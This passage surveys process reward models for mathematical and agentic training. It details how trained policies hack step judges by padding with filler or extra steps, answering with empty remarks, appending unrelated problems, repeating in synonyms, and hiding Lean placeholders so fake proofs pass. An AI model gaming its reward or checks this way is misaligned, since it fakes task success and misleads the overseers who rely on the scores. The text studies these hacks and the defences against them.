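The PRM could still accept a wrong step. In one problem, Alice has a bag with one ball of each of five colors, and Bob has an identical bag. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one for each color. But Bob's bag then holds two balls of the color Alice moved, and he can return either, so there are ten ways. The PRM accepted the count of five, although the error was contained in a single step.

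Best-of-N also applies weaker optimization pressure than training does. Selecting from 1,860 samples can make a particular solution at most 1,860 times as likely as it is in a single sample. If a trick that fools the judge appears in one in a million samples, it will appear in fewer than 0.2% of the selected solutions. The generator in this experiment was never trained against the PRM. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a trick that works once becomes more likely in later samples, including on other problems.

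Training runs also generate many more attempts. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to check proofs. This small academic run generated 256,000 responses over 500 updates, each with 64 proofs and eight responses per proof. Each proof received only about 25 responses, but the run used all 256,000 to adjust the same model. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concludes that PRMs often beat ORMs at selecting solutions, but that their advantage is less clear when they supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

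The other limitation is that Lightman and colleagues counted a selection as a success if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong. How much this matters depends on the problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first error in 3,400 solutions by open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

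A good step judge can even score lower for rejecting solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained one PRM on PRM800K's human labels and another on automatically generated labels. The human-labeled PRM was much better at locating errors, scoring 56.5 on ProcessBench against 40.1. But when each PRM chose among eight solutions, the human-labeled one got fewer answers right (64.9% against 65.9%), and majority vote beat both (66.2%). The differences in the second test are small, but they don't reflect the large gap in the first. The human-labeled PRM also found only 38% of the errors in solutions with correct answers, which was still more than any earlier open PRM in the comparison.

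### The claim of a safety benefit

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is good for alignment as well as accuracy. They say it is more likely to produce reasoning people can follow, and is "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that humans endorse, rather than using outcomes as a proxy for it. They add that its alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, is negative because process supervision performed better than outcome supervision.

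Only the last of these claims rests on their experiments, and it applies to selecting answers in mathematics. It also does not account for the cost of the labels, since an answer key can supply an ORM's training data for free. They support the safety claim by argument, citing Ought's post and Uesato and colleagues, among others. They did not train a policy on the PRM's scores and examine what it learned, or measure whether its reasoning became easier to follow. The argument also assumes that the PRM rewards what the labelers would endorse, but it did not do so in the case of Alice and Bob.

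Mathematics favors a negative tax because avoiding bad steps usually helps a model reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that elsewhere bad behavior can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. A judge that caught the manipulation would make the system safer but lower its ratings. The safety benefit and the tax might well both be larger in such settings than in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues say they don't know how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

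### Accuracy in 2026

ProcessBench has become a standard test of step judges. The judge must identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones. A judge that approves everything scores 0, and one that is right on 90% of error-free solutions and 50% of faulty ones scores 64.

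When the benchmark appeared in December 2024, the best existing PRM scored 42.1. A month later Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, reached 78.3 with a 72-billion-parameter PRM. Smaller PRMs have since come close. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported in *GPRM* that their 14-billion-parameter PRM, which writes an analysis of each step before marking it, scored 75.8. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still ranks a Qwen PRM first in its comparison and attributes this to large-scale step labels.

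Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used PRM800K to train a four-billion-parameter model to reason in writing before marking the steps, which raised its score from 74.3 to 83.0. That is close to the scores of the strongest general models they tested, so the labels from 2023 are still useful. But the older o1-mini scored 87.9 in the benchmark's original tests, higher than any of the 2026 models in their comparison. Scores in the eighties may therefore depend as much on the prompt, and on what counts as an error, as on the judge's ability to find errors.

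Harder proofs separate the judges much more clearly. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,860 steps in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. On the same task of finding the first error, the score of Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM fell from 78.3 to 37.3, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker judges failed by marking nearly every step correct. This is the more dangerous kind of error in training, because the policy would get credit for its mistakes.

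Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran newer judges on both benchmarks. On Hard2Verify, they measured how well each judge distinguished fully correct solutions from flawed ones. They averaged the judge's accuracy on the two groups, so guessing would score 50.

| Judge | ProcessBench (F1) | Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 |
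| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 |

They also repeated the selection test on proofs at International Mathematical Olympiad level that human experts had graded. For each problem, the judge trained on PRM800K checked 16 proofs, and the program picked one at random from those the judge accepted. The chosen proof was correct 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% when picking without a judge. The judge accepted about 79% of all the proofs, of which only 30% were correct.

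## How step scores are combined, and what models do to raise the total

A ranking of whole solutions is enough for best-of-N selection, but for reinforcement learning the developer also needs a rule that uses the step scores to set how much each step is reinforced. A policy can exploit this rule even when the judge has scored every step correctly, as the digit-cancelling model did in the club example.

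Suppose a PRM gives the four lines of a solution 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.60. Line three is wrong, and line four builds on it. The policy could raise its score by correcting line three, but two other changes are easier. It could add six true but useless lines, such as "we should check the units", that score 0.95 each. Or it could replace the whole solution with one such line. The table compares these responses with a sound solution that scores 0.90 on each of its four lines.

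| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solution | 2.60 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.054 |
| Flawed solution plus six filler lines | 8.30 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| One empty remark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sound solution | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.656 |

None of the four rules ranks the sound solution first. Under the sum, the padded wrong solution scores more than twice as high as the sound one. The mean also favors padding, because filler reduces the bad line's effect on the average. Padding doesn't raise the score under the minimum or the product, but both rank the empty remark first, because it attempts nothing and so has no weak line.

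These weaknesses do little harm when the judge is only used to select among responses. A generator rarely answers a problem with a single remark, so the judge rarely has one to pick. That may be why Lightman and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with the product of the step scores as with the minimum. In training, though, a rare response that scores highly becomes common.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

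Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up scores is the main reason policies hack PRMs. Write r_t for the score of step t in a response with n steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits that step with

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−t}r_n

where γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If w is the position of the worst step, then

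G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w

The worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led to it. Steps after it get nothing, because they can't change the minimum score.

In the four-line example, w is 3. With no discount, the sum gives the lines credits of 2.60, 1.65, 0.70 and 0.60, while PURE gives them 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0. A credit of 0.10 can still discourage a step, because the algorithm compares it with the credit from other attempts at the same problem. The sum can also grow without limit as a response gets longer, while PURE's credit stays within the range of a single score.

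PURE doesn't require new training code. The software still adds up scores, but first multiplies each one by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

r\*_i = r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T)

As the constant T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. Training used T = 0.1, at which the four scores in the example add up to 0.104, close to the true minimum of 0.10.

Cheng and colleagues compare the two rules on a nine-step response from one of their training runs. The first three steps planned how to rotate a complex number, and the other six carried out the plan with several mistakes. Their PRM gives bad steps negative scores. Under the sum, the planning steps earned credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps earned negative credits, including one that the PRM had scored highly. Training on these credits would teach the model to plan without solving the problem.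 With the reweighted scores, all nine credits were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest credit.

### Results of training on the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three small Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. When they used the sum of the step scores, training of the seven-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

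With the minimum step score as the total, the model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% of a model trained on an answer key. Training with PRM scores also took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. One would expect faster learning if the step scores are mostly right.

But the 49.3% comes from the best version of the model saved during training. At update 270 of the same run, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. This happened in every run that used the PRM alone. A developer without an answer key would have seen the reward rise and missed the drop. The researchers saw it because they also checked the answers, though they didn't use those checks in training.

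They then added a reward from the answer key for a tenth of the problems, about 800. Training stayed stable, and the model averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks. Most of the gain over either reward alone comes from AMC23, a set of school competition problems, where the model solved 33 of the 40 problems, compared with 24 for either reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged about 46%, compared with about 45%. For the other two Qwen models, the mixture beat the better single reward by 2.0 and 2.7 points. The stability is therefore stronger evidence for the mixture than the 53.3% average. Training on the sum of the step scores still collapsed at update 25, even with the same 800 answers.

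### How the models fooled the PRM

The policies in these runs found three ways to get high scores without solving problems. When the total was the sum of the step scores, they wrote plans instead of solutions. One model, asked to evaluate an expression with three trigonometric fractions, wrote seven steps with headings, the last of which was to add up the results, though it had not calculated any.

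Another hack was to put the whole solution in one step. It appeared when the researchers subtracted the average step score of the other attempts from every step. When step scores are combined by taking the minimum, a ten-step solution has about the same total as a one-step solution of equal quality, but the deduction applies ten times. The software started a new step at each blank line, so the model stopped writing blank lines, and the PRM gave the entire solution a single score. In one such response, the model treated a triangle as right-angled when it wasn't, and got √545 for a length that is really 30. The researchers removed the incentive by making the total deduction independent of the number of steps.

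The PRM-only runs ended when the model began writing almost nothing. It answered problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty (the empty remark in the table). The PRM scores each step from the question and the steps before it, so its score can't reflect that nothing follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this hack inevitable with PRMs of this design, but suggest that a PRM that writes out an analysis might avoid it.

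Answer checks also missed some exploits. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in the mixed reward for another model, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that passed the answer check because they ended in the right answer. Training collapsed at update 365, only five updates after the first such responses appeared. The researchers tried giving no reward to responses that a program flagged as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program did not flag.

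### One judge under four rules

A PRM that writes out its reasoning avoided some of these problems but had others. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM that explains its score for each step, then judges the whole solution. They used it to train a seven-billion-parameter policy under four rules.

The simplest rule used only the final verdict. At first, policies trained this way would attempt the given problem, then add an unrelated one they could solve. One model, asked how many minutes a walk would take, answered 2.5 instead of 204 and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The judge gave the response full marks. Within 50 to 100 updates, the policy was earning the maximum training reward, while its accuracy on test problems fell to almost zero. The team stopped this by giving no reward to responses with more than one answer or any text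 after the answer.

Another rule combined the verdict with the share of steps marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

Here the policy learned to split its work into more steps. At update 80 it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, and by update 270 it took 39. One of the new steps only stated that a number was written in base b. A solution with one bad step and a failing verdict earns 0.379 if it has 19 steps and 0.390 if it has 39. The gain is small, but training divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the 16 attempts at the problem. If all 16 get the same verdict, small differences in the share of correct steps determine which attempts training reinforces.

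A rule from earlier work had the opposite effect with the same judge. It gives each correct step a score of 1 divided by the number of steps, so each step in a ten-step solution earns 0.1, while the only step in a one-step solution earns 1. Training compared each step with the steps in all the other attempts, and the policy learned to label its entire solution as one step, instead of the 39 steps that the other rule encouraged.

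The remaining rule reinforced only correct steps in above-average solutions and discouraged only incorrect steps in below-average ones. Without a penalty for extra steps, solutions kept getting longer, and the PRM detected few of the errors in them. This rule still gave the best result on three benchmarks, at 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict and 38% for training on an answer key.

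These results suggest that learned judges don't always need an answer key. On six benchmarks, the policy trained on the PRM's final verdict averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for the one trained on correct answers. It was also ahead on all six when the team averaged over 16 answers per problem. Neither the PRM's labels nor the policy's reward used correct answers. However, the labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model, so the policy was learning from a much larger model's judgment. The PRM's reward was also a single verdict on the whole solution, even though the PRM checked the steps to reach it. And the researchers wrote their format rules to block a hack that was obvious from test problems with known answers.

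### Agents that keep working

An agent can pad its work with actions as well as sentences. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a paper on training agents with formally checked rewards, describes how an agent can run the same test command several times without fixing anything if a judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. The researchers added checks that give a step −1 for behavior such as repeating a command, and 0 otherwise. An agent can't earn anything from these checks by adding steps, but it could avoid every penalty by doing nothing, so they work only alongside a reward for getting something done.

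*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) reports a cruder form of padding. Its models, which answer questions about charts, earned part of their reward for the length of their reasoning. Some settled into a way of responding that still maximized the reward, and further training could not correct it. The researchers phased in the length reward gradually and withheld it from responses with long runs of blank lines.

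A larger experiment tested how much process reward an agent should get, and for how long. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to edit movie trailers, using a command line and eight tools for inspecting video and sound. The tasks were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and making a final edit with sound and transitions. One Gemini model scored each turn, which counts as a step in this setting. The reward for the finished work came from a different Gemini model, a comparison with the real trailer, or both.

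With a fixed weight on the turn scores, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30 of 50. The finished model averaged 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for a model trained only on outcomes. It kept gathering evidence when it should have been submitting its work, and it ran out of turns or time in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only model.

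This result probably arose because each extra inspection was reasonable on its own, and its score didn't reflect the time it took away from finishing the task. Adding up turn scores can't explain it, because the process part of a turn's credit depended only on how that turn compared with the same turn in other attempts. Crediting a step only for its own score therefore doesn't prevent padding if the judge ignores the time the step takes away from the task. A later section covers methods that keep all later rewards, including the outcome, out of a step's credit.

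Zhao and colleagues then reduced the weight on the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, and trained on outcomes alone after that. The share of unfinished tasks fell to 6.2%.

| Training reward | Three shorter task types | Final edit | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.388 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome plus turn scores, faded out | 0.568 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
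| Outcome plus turn scores, fixed weight | 0.406 | 0.239 | 0.334 |

On the three shorter task types, fading out the turn scores performed almost the same as training on outcomes alone. It helped on the final edit, where tasks took more than 60 turns on average. A long task mixes many good and bad turns, so turn scores can help more.

The researchers chose when to fade out the turn scores after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so developers can't learn from the experiment how to pick the moment in advance. The same Gemini model supplied the entire outcome reward for the final edit and graded the test tasks, so if the trained model had learned to exploit that judge, the test scores would not have revealed it.

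### Outcome checks as the repair

In several of these experiments, researchers fixed the hacking of step scores by giving outcomes more influence over the reward. Cheng and colleagues added answer checks for a tenth of the problems, and Zhao and colleagues switched to outcome rewards partway through training. Another option is to reward good steps only when the outcome is right.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used this approach to train a model that compares two responses and writes a critique of them. Picking the better response by luck is easy when there are only two. The team found that even strong models often paired a correct choice with a poor critique. Their reward is 0 for a wrong choice, and for a right one it is

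1 + λ × (1 if the critique resembles a human's, otherwise 0)

where λ is between 0 and 1. A good critique can earn a bonus, but it can never make a wrong choice score higher than a right one. Measuring resemblance also created a chance to pad. Counting only how many of the human's points the critique covered tended to cause reward hacking, so the team chose a measure that also lowers the score for irrelevant points.

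The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.648 for this method on seven benchmarks, but the individual scores it lists average 0.634. The same calculation gives 0.628 when wrong choices can also receive the critique bonus, and 0.616 when there is no critique bonus. Limiting the bonus to right choices therefore helped much less than a reader would infer from the reported average. Late in training, though, critique quality stalled or declined without this limit.

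These repairs all require outcome data, so they can't be used on tasks that lack it. Such tasks were part of Ought's reason for supervising steps. Without outcome data, developers also lose the easiest way to notice that a policy is fooling the judge. When outcome data is available but incomplete, combining it with step scores seems better than using either alone, because a response then has to satisfy both. However, the repetitive answers in PURE show that a policy can sometimes satisfy both without doing good work.

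DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks when it trained its R1 models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it used answer checks, test cases and simple format rules because policies tended to hack learned reward models in large training runs, whether those models judged outcomes or steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, reports that DeepSeek tried PRMs early on but gave them up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or tell whether one was correct. The company also wrote that a learned step judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs resource-intensive retraining.

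DeepSeek was describing the judges of early 2025, and the final-verdict reward in *ScalePRM* suggests that "inevitably" was too strong. But the length of DeepSeek's training run helps explain its caution. One of the R1 models trained for 10,400 updates with 512 responses each. PURE's PRM-only run used the same number of responses per update and failed at update 270, less than 3% of the way through a run as long as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek did use learned judges of whole responses for general tasks such as writing, which have no answer key. It limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates because longer training on their scores could lead to reward hacking.

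Large training runs in 2026 still used rewards for how a model works, but at least one phased them out. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the reward for Kimi K2.5, a model that divides a task among several sub-agents:

reward = task result + λ₁ × speedup from working in parallel + λ₂ × sub-agents finishing their work

Kimi's developers reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training. The extra rewards encouraged the model to try working in parallel early on, and removing them later kept it from continuing to earn reward by starting sub-agents it didn't need. The developers did not publish enough detail for others to reproduce the training, so their account doesn't show how much this reduction helped.

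## What learned step judges miss, and checks that miss less

Some policies in the last section exploited the rule for combining step scores, while others exploited the judge's mistakes. A learned step judge picks up features that good steps tend to share, but some of them, such as a confident tone and tidy notation, are just as easy to produce in a wrong step.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether open PRMs can tell valid reasoning from fluent writing, using two sizes of the Skywork PRM and one of Alibaba's Qwen PRMs. Skywork's step scores estimate how likely the solution is to succeed, so they scored each solution by its last step. Qwen's PRM looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score.

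### Scores before and after an edit

The researchers had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench and compared the scores before and after. Four kinds of edit changed only the wording, while the other four broke the link between question and solution or added an unsupported assumption. The table gives the average change for the seven-billion-parameter PRMs, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
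|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making the text longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Making the text shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapping in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording nearly always moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. The PRMs caught the other edits unevenly. Skywork missed most of the added assumptions, such as a remark that a and b are both greater than 20. Qwen usually caught those, but its scores hardly fell when the question was missing. The evidence on swapped questions is unclear. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalizes them and Qwen largely doesn't, but their reported averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

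They conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen's PRM, since a PRM that detected only fluency would not take off 0.85 when the numbers stop matching. Some of the misses also follow from what a PRM is trained to do, because each line of a solution may be correct even if the solution answers the wrong question. But a policy can exploit this, as when the model that Rahman and colleagues trained earned full marks by adding an unrelated problem it could solve.

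### Training on the scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, with a PRM as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, about one problem in 30. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero.

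The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To see how much of its reward came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so the researchers attribute 43% of the gain to style.

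Because accuracy stayed near zero, much of the other 57% may come from mathematical content that the judge overrates rather than from better reasoning. The 43% is also uncertain, because rewording can introduce errors, and the researchers did not reword the untrained model's solutions for comparison.

Still, the drop is about eight times the 0.02 drop from rewording ordinary solutions in the first test. The comparison is rough because that test used the larger Skywork PRM, but a difference like this is to be expected from optimization. If a judge overrates certain phrases, the effect hardly shows in ordinary solutions, which seldom contain many of them, but training then produces solutions full of them. A PRM can therefore pass a test on ordinary solutions and still be easy to exploit.

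The policy trained on Qwen's scores ended up answering with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high. The same is true of the "Thank you." that Cheng and colleagues' policies ended with.

Qwen's PRM had looked like the safest of the three in another test, where the researchers ran an automated search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The search raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same text worked almost as well on problems from another year. The search had little effect on the larger Skywork PRM's scores, and Qwen's went down.

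The search had to leave the flawed solution in place. When the worst step sets the score, added text can help only by changing how the judge reads that step. The policy didn't have to keep the solution, so it could delete every step, including the flawed one. Scoring by the worst step makes it hard to cover up a mistake, but it gives the policy no reason to attempt the problem. A developer could require a final answer, as Rahman and colleagues did, though a policy might then learn to add a guess.

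### How far the result extends

The policy in this experiment could hardly solve any of its training problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and fooling the judge was almost the only way to raise the reward. The policy's accuracy also had little room to fall, so an unhelpful PRM would have produced much the same curve as a harmful one. The researchers did not check whether training the same policy with an answer key would have failed too. The training set had only 30 problems, and the automated search used eight solutions and tested the result on eight others. All the PRMs were open models with at most seven billion parameters, and none wrote out its reasoning before scoring a step.

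Rahman and colleagues used a stronger policy, 17,000 problems and a PRM that explained its marks. Training with this PRM improved accuracy more than training with an answer key did. They also trained a version of the PRM that gave marks without explanations. It was slightly better at finding errors on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7) but was a worse source of reward. The policy trained with it averaged 44.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 47.4% for the policy trained with the explaining PRM. The policy never saw the explanations, so they can only have helped by improving the PRM's marks on the solutions the policy wrote during training. So a PRM's ProcessBench score doesn't settle how well it will hold up in training, and Tiwari and colleagues' results aren't necessarily typical of all PRMs.

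### Generous and strict mistakes

Studies of learned judges usually have no exact measure of how good each response was. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that has one. A security program allows or blocks an agent's action based on ten facts, such as which tool the agent wants to use and the user's role. A model has to explain the decision by naming the facts that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of facts, so a computer can work out exactly which facts mattered in each case.

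The true score of an explanation combines precision P, the share of the cited facts that mattered, with recall R, the share of the necessary facts that it cites:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

The score also includes deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three facts determined a decision, and an explanation cites those three along with five irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 3/8, so it scores 0.55. A judge that ignores precision would give it a 1.

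The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model against an exact judge and several faulty ones, for 150 updates each. The true score before training was 0.73. The table shows each judge's score at the end of training and the true score on new cases, averaged where there were two runs.

| Judge used in training | Judge's own score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Checks only that the cited facts are sufficient | 0.99 | 0.65 |
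| Checks only recall | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with judges that did not penalize irrelevant facts. The number of cited facts rose from between five and six to about eight with the judge that checked only sufficiency. The model learned almost nothing from the judge that checked only the stated decision, because every attempt soon got the maximum score and 137 of the 150 updates had no score differences to learn from.

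The judge with a missing rule gave scores that were much too low, but it did no measurable harm because it still ranked the explanations almost correctly. The language model also ranked explanations well, preferring the worse of two only 9% of the time in a check on explanations with known scores. That result comes from a single training run.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers who must choose prefer a judge that is too strict to one that is too generous. They estimate that a generous judge does 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reaches the model. But random misreading did about as much damage as the sufficiency judge in these runs, so strictness alone isn't much protection. The clearer advantage of a strict judge is that a developer will investigate a score of 0.43, whereas a score of 0.99 looks like success.

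When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, the sufficiency judge lowered the true score in all ten runs. The loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.2 originally. The researchers could not explain the difference, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Proof checkers

A proof assistant never accepts an invalid inference, a property logicians call soundness. One example is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs as well as programs. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the rules of logic, so confident wording makes no difference. Lean would accept a proof that 16/64 equals 1/4, but it would reject any proof of a general rule for crossing out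 shared digits, because the rule is false.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use Lean as a step judge during training. If a proof succeeds, every tactic in it scores 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. They then subtract the success rate of attempts at that theorem from each score. If a quarter of the attempts succeeded, a tactic's step credit is 0.75 in a complete proof, −0.30 before an error, and −0.35 at or after the error.

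Valid tactics in failed proofs get a penalty because Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful. It accepts a step that proves a fact the rest of the proof never uses. If each valid step got a positive score, a policy could raise its score by proving such facts, much as other policies padded their solutions with filler.

Before this training, one of the models solved 56.7% of a set of competition problems, given 64 attempts at each. It solved 56.8% after training on step scores alone, 57.9% after training on the outcome alone, and 59.2% after training on both. For a second model, the three methods' results were within half a percentage point of each other. The step scores also depended on the outcome, since a tactic could score 1 only in a complete proof. A step judge that never passes an invalid inference therefore improved results only slightly, at best, over checking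 the finished proof. Lean's check of the whole proof is already reliable, so the step scores had no lucky answers to remove.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. Suppose the club's treasurer wants a proof that every child will get at least three dollars, and a model writes the formal statement so that it applies only to clubs with no members. Lean will accept a proof, because such a club has no child who gets less. The instructions for *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, count an unfaithful statement as a failure even if it compiles. According to them, a faithful statement of a real theorem can almost never be proved by automatic tactics alone, so an easy proof suggests that something is missing from the statement.

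Someone therefore still has to make a fallible judgment, but about a few lines per theorem instead of every step of every proof. If people write the statement beforehand and software checks that the policy hasn't altered it, the policy can't exploit that judgment. The risk of exploitation is greater when the policy writes both the statement and the proof.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with a placeholder, and testing software normally searches the text for it. Vamshi and Yang (*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, 2026) found that one of the three models they tested, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, sometimes wrote proofs that depended on the placeholder without showing it in the text. These proofs compiled and passed the search. The researchers caught them by having Lean list the assumptions behind every finished theorem. The table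 shows the results for 659 problems from a university mathematics competition.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Writing whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

For whole proofs, making four times as many attempts added one real solution and four false ones. As with best-of-N selection, more attempts gave the model more chances to get past a faulty check. The other two models produced no false proofs of this kind, and DeepSeek had already reported this behavior in the model that did. The kernel had recorded the missing step, but the testing software didn't read that record.

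*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes nine kinds of code that a model trained on Lean's verdicts used to get fake proofs to compile. The developers detect them by comparing the structure of each proof with the original problem. Adding a check like this is easier to trust than repairing a learned judge, because the intended rule is exact and a programmer can check whether the software enforces it. There may still be other kinds of code that get fake proofs past the check.

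### Tasks without a formal goal

A sound step checker needs a formal statement of the goal, exact rules for what counts as a valid step, and premises it can take as given. Mathematics can supply all three. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) extends formal checking to logic problems in ordinary language, but those problems come with their premises already written in formal logic.

Most everyday work has no such translation. If an agent handles a club's purchases, a program can check that the amounts add up and that each payment stays within a limit. It can't check whether a supplier is honest or a complaint is tactful, because nobody has an exact rule for either. Writing one would take the same judgment that the checker was supposed to replace. Even when the rule is clear, such as a requirement that the goods have arrived, the program has to rely on somebody's report that they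 have.

Developers often combine exact checks with a learned judge, and a policy can learn to exploit the weaker of the two. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, uses a language model as the judge for checks that code can't make. An agent in training learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

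### Formal rules for an agent's actions

*Lean4AgenticRL* is an attempt to bring formal checking to programming and other computer work. The penalties for repeated commands described earlier are one part of its reward. The task's tests supply an outcome score of 1 or −1. Each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug or writing the fix, also gets a score of 1 or −1, depending on whether it achieved its goal. An action's reward is

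reward = outcome + w × stage score

where w is 0.5 if the task succeeded and 0.2 if it failed. An action in a good stage of a failed task gets −0.8, and one in a bad stage of a successful task gets 0.5, so good stages can't make up for failure. If an action breaks one of the formal rules, its reward is at most −1 regardless of the other scores.

Those rules are simple enough for code to apply, so an agent can't avoid a penalty through persuasive wording. They penalize running the same command three times in a row, rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed, commands that only wait or exit, scripts that only print fixed text, and turns in which the agent does nothing.

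The researchers trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without the penalties, which are a handful of mechanical rules. The model solved 44.0% of a set of software problems before training, 56.0% after training with the penalties, and 49.4% after training without them. Without the penalties, it also ran 67% more repeated commands than before training. The padding therefore eliminated more than half of the possible improvement, and the penalties largely prevented it.

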